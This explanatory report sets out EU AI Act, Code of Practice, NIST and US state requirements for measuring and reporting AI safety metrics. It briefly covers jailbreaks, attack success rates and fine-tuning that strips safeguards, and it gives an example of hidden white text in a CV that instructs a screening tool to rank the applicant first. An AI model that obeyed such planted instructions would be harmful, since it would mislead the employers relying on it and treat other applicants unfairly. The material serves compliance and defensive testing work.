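# Safety metrics under the EU AI Act and NIST-aligned programmes

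## Which rules apply, to whom and from when

Safety metrics are figures that describe how an AI system fails, such as how often it produces harmful material or how easily users get around its safeguards. In the European Union, the duty to produce them comes mainly from the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In the United States, it comes from a few state laws and from risk programmes that companies and public bodies build on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

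EU and US rules require companies to measure and report, but they set almost no pass marks for safety. None of the instruments described here sets a general maximum for harmful outputs or for successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Most of the numbers they contain are reporting deadlines or thresholds for coverage, based on computing power or revenue. Companies therefore have to choose their own limits and be ready to defend them.

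A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 is the closest EU law comes to a limit on outputs. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, nobody may market a system intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Providers will need test results to demonstrate this, but there is no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

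Four measures are common in this field. The *harmful content rate* is the share of outputs in a defined set that are harmful under a stated grading rule. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. The *attack success rate* is the share of jailbreak attempts in a test that succeed under a stated attack budget. The *jailbreak incident rate* is the number of confirmed jailbreaks in real use, divided by a stated amount of use. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack.

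### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The AI Act's heaviest measurement duties apply to high-risk AI systems and to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A system is an application that does a job, and the model is the trained component inside it.

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A listed use does not always make a system high-risk, because a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk. The provider must then document that assessment, show it to the authorities on request and register the system.

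The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product regulated under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body before sale). The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. AI used only for convenience, performance or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside vehicles and aircraft, where the AI requirements apply through each sector's own rules instead of directly through the AI Act.

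A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The most capable of these models carry systemic risk, meaning that their failures could cause harm across the EU market. Article 51, which DATUREX reproduces, presumes that a model has this level of capability if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold triggers legal duties but does not measure the model's safety. Article 55, excerpted in *GPAI models*, requires the provider to evaluate the model, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

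Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or model and places it on the market under its own name. They also apply to companies based outside the EU that supply the EU market. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank that buys a hiring tool. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes the deployer's duties of competent human oversight and informing the people affected as an extension of familiar duties from data protection and employment law. One company can have several roles at once. For example, a developer that sells a CV-screening product built on its own frontier model is responsible for the model under Article 55 and, once the high-risk rules apply, for the product as well.

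### The AI Office and the national authorities

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Their providers have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

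The Office began using these powers within weeks. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional Article 55 questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative before August and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have the paperwork.

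National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety in each member state, supervise most AI systems, as opposed to models. The 2026 amendment transferred part of this work to the AI Office, which now has exclusive charge of systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office also supervises systems within the very large online platforms and search engines designated under EU law. Some of these systems remain under national supervision, including AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

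National supervision is behind schedule. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. In mid-2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had given the Commission a confirmed point of contact, and that three more states had done so provisionally. For now, the maker of a hiring tool may have no working regulator in its country, even though large model developers already face questions from theirs.

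### What the Code of Practice and the standards are worth in law

The Act states its duties in general terms, and companies can fill in the detail in more than one way. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the main instrument for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

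The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it are still bound by the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole text, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Under Article 55, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces it, providers of models with systemic risk who follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

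A harmonised standard has more legal weight than the Code. It is a European technical standard, and once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. This means the authorities must treat the company as compliant on the points the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Following the Code creates no such presumption. Recital 41 of the amending regulation describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", though providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, as it has this one. In practice, a provider that signs the Code gets an accepted way to present its case and some goodwill.

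Standards are voluntary too, but few providers of high-risk systems will want to comply without them, because each would have to devise its own test procedure for a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" and hope that the authority agrees. The European standards bodies were still writing the AI Act standards in the summer of 2026, and this delay was one of the main reasons for changing the timetable.

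### The amended timetable

The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for regulated products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. The Commission had proposed to link the start to the readiness of standards and guidance. The final text sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are finished (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

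The delay does not apply to general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in its summary of the amendments. However, the original Act gives general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

High-risk systems already on sale get a more generous exemption. Under Article 111(2), a system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules apply stays outside them until its design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this to later units of the same type and model, so a provider that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones without new certification. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption may not last long for software that its maker updates every few weeks, depending largely on what the authorities accept as a significant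 change.

The amendment left in dispute when providers of high-risk systems must start monitoring them after release (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73). The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and both articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, therefore treats both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The wording gives this reading some support. The original Act deferred the product route until August 2027, together with "the corresponding obligations" anywhere in the regulation. The new text drops that phrase, which taken literally brings the monitoring and reporting duties forward by a year.

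The European Commission has taken the opposite view. In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for member-state delegations, officials reasoned that Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, belongs to the postponed part of Chapter III, so no system is high-risk until Article 6 applies. On this reading, duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act may formally apply before then, but they bind nobody. The slides dealt with the proposal and have no legal force, though the adopted text keeps the structure the argument relies on.

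The Commission's reading seems better, and Article 111(2) also supports it. Any system that a provider could be monitoring today reached the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, so the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly after they do. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans, which would be strange if the duty were already in force. A company can reasonably plan for Articles 72 and 73 to take practical effect with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. However, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and a device maker that wants to avoid any risk from the literal reading could start an incident log now at modest cost. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk don't face this uncertainty, because their duty to report serious incidents comes from Article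 55 and already applies.

### How voluntary NIST guidance acquires force

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Its common reference point is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. Both documents are voluntary. NIST cannot fine organisations for ignoring them and does not certify compliance, and the framework expressly lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The framework gains legal force only when a legislature, an agency or a customer refers to it.

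Texas has the clearest example of a state law that does so. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to incite self-harm, discriminate unlawfully or cause certain other harms. A company has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own internal review and substantially complied with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Compliance alone is not enough. A company also has a defence if it finds the violation through red-teaming (testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail), whether or not it follows NIST. This gives safety teams a direct legal reason to test and to keep the records.

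Colorado's position is less settled. Its 2024 act on high-risk AI (SB 24-205) offered a defence to companies that found and cured a violation while following the NIST framework or a comparable one. It also made the framework a standard for judging whether a deployer's risk programme was reasonable. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to revise it, and in 2025 they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording may have changed, so it needs checking against the current statute before a compliance programme relies on it.

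The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, governs the AI they buy. Both bind agencies, not their suppliers, but an agency can follow the NIST framework itself and require its suppliers to do the same by contract. Private customers can also do this. If a bank's contract requires its AI vendor to maintain a NIST-aligned programme, a vendor that lets the programme lapse is in breach, even though the NIST framework is voluntary.

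### State laws on frontier developers, and Washington

Three states have gone further and passed laws specifically for the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model can be classed as having systemic risk under the EU AI Act without bringing its developer under SB 53. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they incorporate national and international standards. NIST guidance is an obvious candidate, which gives it another indirect legal role.

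New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and the state has already opened registration for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

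Congress has not passed a comparable law. The AI policy publication Transformer reviewed three major frontier AI proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. As of 4 December 2026, none of them was law, and none would override stronger state laws if it passed.

At federal level, companies instead signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

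The table gives the position as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Binding or voluntary | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on systems generating non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Binding | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties, listed uses (Annex III) | Mainly providers; some duties for deployers | Binding | 2 December 2027 |
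| AI Act: high-risk duties, regulated products (Annex I) | Mainly providers; some duties for deployers | Binding | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Model providers, with extra duties for systemic risk | Binding | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models marketed before August 2025 by 2 August 2027 |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories | Voluntary; no presumption of conformity | Published 10 July 2025 |
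| Harmonised standards | Providers that choose to follow them | Voluntary; presumption of conformity | On citation in the Official Journal |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | January 2023 |
| Texas HB 149 | Developers and deployers of AI in Texas | Binding; NIST profile forms part of a defence | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Binding as enacted in 2024; check current text | 30 June 2026, under the 2025 postponement |
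| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million revenue | Binding | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million revenue | Binding | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Binding | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadline 31 December 2026 |
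| Frontier AI bills in Congress | Nobody yet | Not law | None |

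## What has to be written down and reported

A company records its safety measurements in different documents depending on what it sells and where. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models write a Model Report for the AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems keep a technical file for the authorities and write instructions for the organisations that use the system. In the United States, NIST suggests records for companies to keep, and California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish some of theirs. The contents differ, so a company could complete one document and still lack a figure that another requires.

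### The Model Report

Providers that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice commit to giving the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on their models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the report's contents in Measures 7.1 to 7.5 and the rules for updating and delivering it in Measures 7.6 and 7.7. A provider may cover several models in one report if the risk assessment of one can't be understood without the others. Smaller companies may go into less detail.

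The first part describes the model (Measure 7.1). The company explains how it built the model, how people use it and how the versions on sale differ in their safeguards. It also provides the model's specification, which covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). The AI Office can use the list of refusal topics to compare the test results with what the company itself counts as a failure.

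The company must then justify releasing the model by explaining in detail why its systemic risks are acceptable (Measure 7.2). This includes the safety margin it has left for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that users manage to get around. The argument rests on criteria from the company's Safety and Security Framework, a separate document about its general methods. In the Framework, the company decides where to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

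It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Suppose a company accepts a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens because its filters block nearly all harmful requests. One such condition would be someone finding a jailbreak that reliably gets past the filters, and the company would have to update the report if that happened. In effect, companies set some of their own triggers for reassessment, and the AI Office can hold them to those triggers.

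Most of the measurements belong under Measure 7.3, which requires the company to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the company describes the tasks, method, scoring and elicitation, meaning the technical work testers did to bring out the model's full abilities. It compares the scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where they apply. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model.

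In a hypothetical example, a company gives a model 200 hacking tasks. The released version completes 4, a version without safeguards completes 120, and human professionals complete 90. The first figure alone would make the model look harmless. The other two show that it outperforms professionals without its safeguards, so it is safe only while they hold. When the decision to release depends on safeguards, as it does here, the company must also test them under attack, for instance by jailbreaking the model or fine-tuning it (further training that can remove safeguards).

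The company must attach at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice prevents it from showing only flattering examples, and the reader can see whether the grader applied the scoring rule sensibly. But five samples will usually miss rare failures. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, the chance that five random samples include at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. At a failure rate of 10 percent, the chance is about 41 percent. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, and it would need one to check a low failure rate.

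Measure 7.3 also covers the safeguards. The company describes each one, explains why it is robust enough against attack, and states its limitations. It gives a similar account of the security measures that protect the model from theft, and outlines how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose those evaluators. It may do without external evaluation if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then justify this in the report and allow for the extra uncertainty. Under Measure 7.5, it tells the AI Office about developments that change the wider risks, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

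These requirements concern systemic risks, which leaves out much of what people usually mean by AI safety. Every signatory must assess four: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code lists hateful content, discrimination and child sexual abuse material as examples for companies to consider when they look for further systemic risks. If a company concludes that none of these is a systemic risk of its model, its Model Report may contain no general harmful content rate and no bias figure.

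### Deadlines and updates

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late. The company must then send an interim version straight away, which only has to contain the argument for release and the changes in the wider risk picture. The test results behind that argument can therefore reach the Office up to three weeks after the public gets the model.

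A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Examples include a serious incident or near miss, a material change in the model's abilities or use, and new research showing that the original tests were misleading. If the company itself makes a material change to the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. For other triggers, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time". The company must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

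A company must also provide an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. Each update includes a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the changes, so the AI Office can follow how the company's view of the model has developed.

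A further exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, a model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks (apart from minor increases that add no material risk), and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the company does not have to provide six-monthly updates, use external evaluators or publish a summary.

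The exemption saves companies from repeating work on lesser models, but much depends on which reference model they choose. A company may use a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and such a model may never have had its own Model Report. The company must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

### What the public sees, and what non-signatories must keep

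Signatories do not have to publish the full Model Report. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish a summary, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company makes the first judgement about whether a summary is needed. It may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The measure does not require the summary to include an attack success rate, a sample size or a scoring rule.

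Signatories keep further records in case the AI Office asks for them. Measure 10.1 requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. Signatories must keep these records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They report serious incidents separately, in reports with their own fields and deadlines.

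*Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the documentation duties for developers outside the Code, such as Meta. Section 1 applies to general-purpose models and covers details including the architecture, training data, computing power, energy use and, where applicable, methods for detecting bias in the data. Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk and requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and their results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe its arrangements for adversarial testing.

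Annex XI is much shorter than the Code and has no rule on random samples, human baselines or comparisons with and without safeguards. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could leave these out and still complete every field, although it would also have to satisfy the AI Office under Article 55.

### The technical file for a high-risk system

For high-risk systems, the main record is the technical documentation. The provider must draw it up before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, according to the amended wording of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 11*. Its readers are the national authorities and the notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems. Article 11 does not require the provider to publish it. The provider keeps it for ten years after the system goes on the market, as Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations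 for AI providers* notes.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, as they stood before the July 2026 amendment. The fields that matter most for measurement are these:

- **Test methods and results (point 2(g)).** The provider describes its test data and procedures and gives the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. It includes the test logs and all test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign.
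- **Expected performance (point 3).** The provider states the overall accuracy it expects, the accuracy for the specific groups on whom people will use the system, and the foreseeable unintended outcomes.
- **Choice of metrics (point 4).** The provider explains why its performance metrics suit this particular system.
- **Changes (points 2(f) and 6).** The provider records both the changes it planned in advance and the relevant changes it made over the system's life.
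- **Monitoring (point 9).** The provider describes how it will evaluate performance after release and attaches its monitoring plan.

Point 4 has no counterpart in most corporate test reports, and it could matter a good deal. If only 5 percent of applicants are suitable, a CV-screening tool that rejected everybody would be 95 percent accurate but useless. A provider that reported accuracy alone would struggle to explain why that metric was appropriate. It would do better to also report how many suitable applicants the tool rejected, overall and for each group.

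The signatures also give authorities a named person to question about each test report. A company that tests continuously with automated software will need to decide which results count as a test report and who signs them.

Annex IV has no field for a harmful content rate or an attack success rate. It requires the provider to describe its cybersecurity measures and the sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a careful provider of a chatbot-based system would report both rates there. The omission makes sense for a credit-scoring model, which outputs a number rather than text, but less so for high-risk systems built on language models.

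A provider that follows harmonised standards can list them, but a provider that does not must describe in detail how it met each requirement. Providers that prepare before the standards are finished therefore have the most to write. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may use a simplified form for their documentation. The Commission has to produce this form, and notified bodies must accept it.

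### The instructions for use

A deployer does not normally see the technical file, so it relies on the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to state the accuracy metrics and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and the deployer can expect. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels, and any that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including through foreseeable misuse.

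For the CV-screening tool, such a circumstance might be an applicant who hides a line of white text in a CV telling the system to rank it first. If the provider knows that this sometimes works, it needs to describe the problem in the instructions, because the employer is the one who can check for hidden text.

Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", a phrase it does not define. Hiring, credit and exam scoring are surely appropriate cases, since the deployer uses the output to choose between people. Annex IV also requires the provider to keep group figures in its technical file, and the provider would struggle to justify withholding them from a customer that may have to answer for discrimination.

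The instructions may also become public. Under the 2024 text of Annex VIII, providers of most systems with listed uses must upload the instructions to the EU's public database, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement and migration. Some of the main accuracy figures for high-risk systems could then be easier to find than any figure in a Model Report.

### The NIST functions and the Generative AI Profile

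NIST provides no equivalent of these forms. Each organisation decides what records to keep under the four functions of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). *Govern* covers responsibilities, policies and how much risk the organisation will tolerate, and it applies at every stage. *Map* covers what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. *Measure* covers choosing metrics and testing. *Manage* covers responding to the results, including monitoring and repairs after release.

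For example, a bank with a customer chatbot would decide who has the authority to switch it off (Govern), identify the risk of abusive answers (Map), test how often they occur (Measure), and fix the fault or withdraw the chatbot (Manage).

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, suggests specific actions for generative AI under each of these functions. Each action's identifier gives its function (GV, MP, MS or MG), subcategory and position in the list, so MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.7. The table shows the actions most directly relevant to safety metrics.

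| Subject | Identifier | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | MG-2.2-005 | Analyse outputs for harmful content, misinformation, weapons-related material and non-consensual intimate images |
| Harmful content | MG-3.2-005 | Use filters to prevent harmful, false, illegal or violent content |
| Harmful content and bias | MS-2.11-001 | Use suitable benchmarks to quantify bias, stereotyping and hateful content, and document their limitations |
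| Attacks | MS-2.6-007 | Regularly evaluate whether people can get around the safety measures |
| Attacks | MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system against misuse and attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning |
| Attacks | MS-2.7-008 | Check that fine-tuning has not weakened safety and security controls |
| Bias | MS-2.11-002 | Measure performance across demographic groups and apply fairness metrics; label a sample of real traffic for denigrating content |
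| Bias | MS-2.11-004 | Measure and document sources of bias in training and test data |
| Monitoring | MG-4.1-002 | Set up monitoring after deployment and evaluate whether it works |
| Monitoring | MG-4.2-001 | Publish reports on performance, feedback and improvements |
| Incidents | GV-4.3-002 | Decide the minimum contents of an incident report |
| Incidents | MG-4.3-001 | Check after an incident that the response followed procedure and worked |
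| Incidents | MG-4.3-002 | Record and track errors, near misses and negative impacts |
| Incidents | MG-4.3-003 | Report incidents where the law requires it |
| Corrective action | MG-4.2-002 | Find the root causes of harmful-content incidents and take preventive measures |
| Corrective action | MS-2.7-006 | Measure how many recommendations from security checks and incidents the organisation implements |

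The Profile is more specific than the EU documents on everyday harms. MS-2.11-002 describes something close to a harmful content rate in real use, in which people label the denigrating outputs in a fraction of live traffic and calculate how common they are. MS-2.7-006 is unusual because it measures the organisation instead of the model. A company that finds 40 weaknesses in a year and fixes 10 of them has an implementation rate of 25 percent.

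Some of the suggestions concern the quality of measurements and how organisations use them. Under GV-1.3-002, an organisation sets minimum performance thresholds and uses them when deciding whether to release a system, but NIST does not supply the thresholds. MS-2.13-001 concerns whether a metric captures the concept it is meant to measure, such as hatefulness. Under MS-1.1-009, an organisation should record the risks it cannot quantify and the reason it cannot quantify them. This record takes little effort to keep and prevents readers from mistaking a missing figure for a low one.

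These records are mostly internal, and NIST does not collect them. MG-4.2-001 is the Profile's clearest suggestion to publish anything. In Texas, however, a company that relies on the Profile in its defence will need its internal records as evidence.

NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, updated in 2026, still lists the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, along with a plan for a new profile on critical infrastructure. If NIST revises the Generative AI Profile in the same way, it would probably edit MG-2.2-005, which mentions misinformation, and could also change the actions on bias. A company should therefore record which version its programme follows and keep a copy.

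### What the states make developers publish or have audited

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report that covers basic matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These developers also explain in their safety frameworks how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and respond to critical safety incidents.

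SB 53 has a narrow scope. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that often insults its users or favours one group over another falls well outside that definition, so the law does not require its developer to publish anything about this behaviour. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or security. The published documents are about as detailed as the EU's published summary, but the EU also requires a much fuller report to a regulator, which SB 53 does not.

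New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but only Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, starting in 2028. Until then, nobody outside the company has a general duty under these three laws to check that it follows its published framework. An auditor with access to internal records could find that a company had skipped a test promised in its framework, which someone reading only the published documents would be unlikely to notice.

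### How completely companies report their results

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies fill in their Model Reports, because the full versions go to the AI Office. Public evaluation results give some indication of how companies usually report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines about 102,000 reported results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Anka Reuel was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code.

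The researchers checked whether each result came with the basic settings another team would need to reproduce it, such as the prompt template and maximum answer length. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5 percent of results. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results, the evaluators' reports included 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers' reports included none. The median benchmark's documentation included only 10.7 percent of the information in the researchers' reporting scheme.

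Missing settings matter because different teams often get different scores. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second score to compare. A single published score is therefore weak evidence when the reader does not know how the company obtained it.

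The study covers public benchmark results, many of which have nothing to do with safety, and most were not subject to any of the reporting rules described above. Part of the gap may also come from the databases the researchers used, if contributors copied scores without their settings. A company may well have kept the missing details internally and could give them to the AI Office. But the missing information is largely what Measure 7.3 requires, and a company that starts to collect it only when a Model Report is due may have to rerun its tests.

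### Six items compared

In the table, "required" under the Model Report means that signatories of the Code have committed to it. The SB 53 column covers the duties of large developers.

| Item | Model Report (Code) | Technical file (Annex IV) | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Generative AI Profile (NIST) | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Required only if part of a systemic risk | Absent as a separate measure | Absent as a separate measure | Suggested | Absent |
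| Jailbreaks | Required where safeguards limit a systemic risk | Absent by name; cybersecurity measures required | Absent by name; level of cybersecurity required | Suggested | Absent by name |
| Robustness | Required for safeguards | Required | Required | Suggested | Absent |
| Bias | Required only if part of a systemic risk | Required | Required when appropriate | Suggested | Absent |
| Incidents | Required as a reason to update; details go in a separate report | Absent; separate report | Absent | Suggested | Required, in a separate report to the state |
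| Corrective action | Required, as updated safeguards and a changelog | Required, as a record of relevant changes | Absent; maintenance measures only | Suggested | Required, as a published process for responding to incidents |

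## Measuring how often a system produces harmful content

None of these documents specifies a method for measuring harmful content, so each company has to design its own test. The decisions it makes before testing begins can change the measured rate of harmful content a hundredfold for the same model.

### From a policy to a rate

Measurement starts with a list of harm categories, such as hate, self-harm, violence and sexual content, and a grading rule for each. A good rule settles in advance how to grade awkward cases, such as a slur in a novelist's dialogue or an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives dangerous instructions. If two people grade the same hundred outputs separately, their disagreements will show where the rule is vague. The company should fix the rule before testing the system, because a team that rewrites it after seeing the results can easily change it so that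 failures no longer count.

The rule must also define what counts as one output. Single replies are the easiest to grade, but some failures only become visible over a whole conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, so grading one reply at a time could miss these failures. The choice also affects the reported rate. If 0.1 percent of replies are harmful and the failures are independent, about 2 percent of 20-reply conversations contain at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.999^20), and a company could honestly publish either figure.

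Next the company chooses its prompts and fixes the set-up: the model version, system prompt, tools, sampling settings and active safeguards. The set-up is easy to get wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the original runs. Some products also switch models partway through. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics. A tester who didn't log which model replied would measure a blend of the two.

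The company then runs the prompts and grades the outputs. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer the first time and a harmful one the second. The company should therefore also state how many outputs it graded for each prompt.

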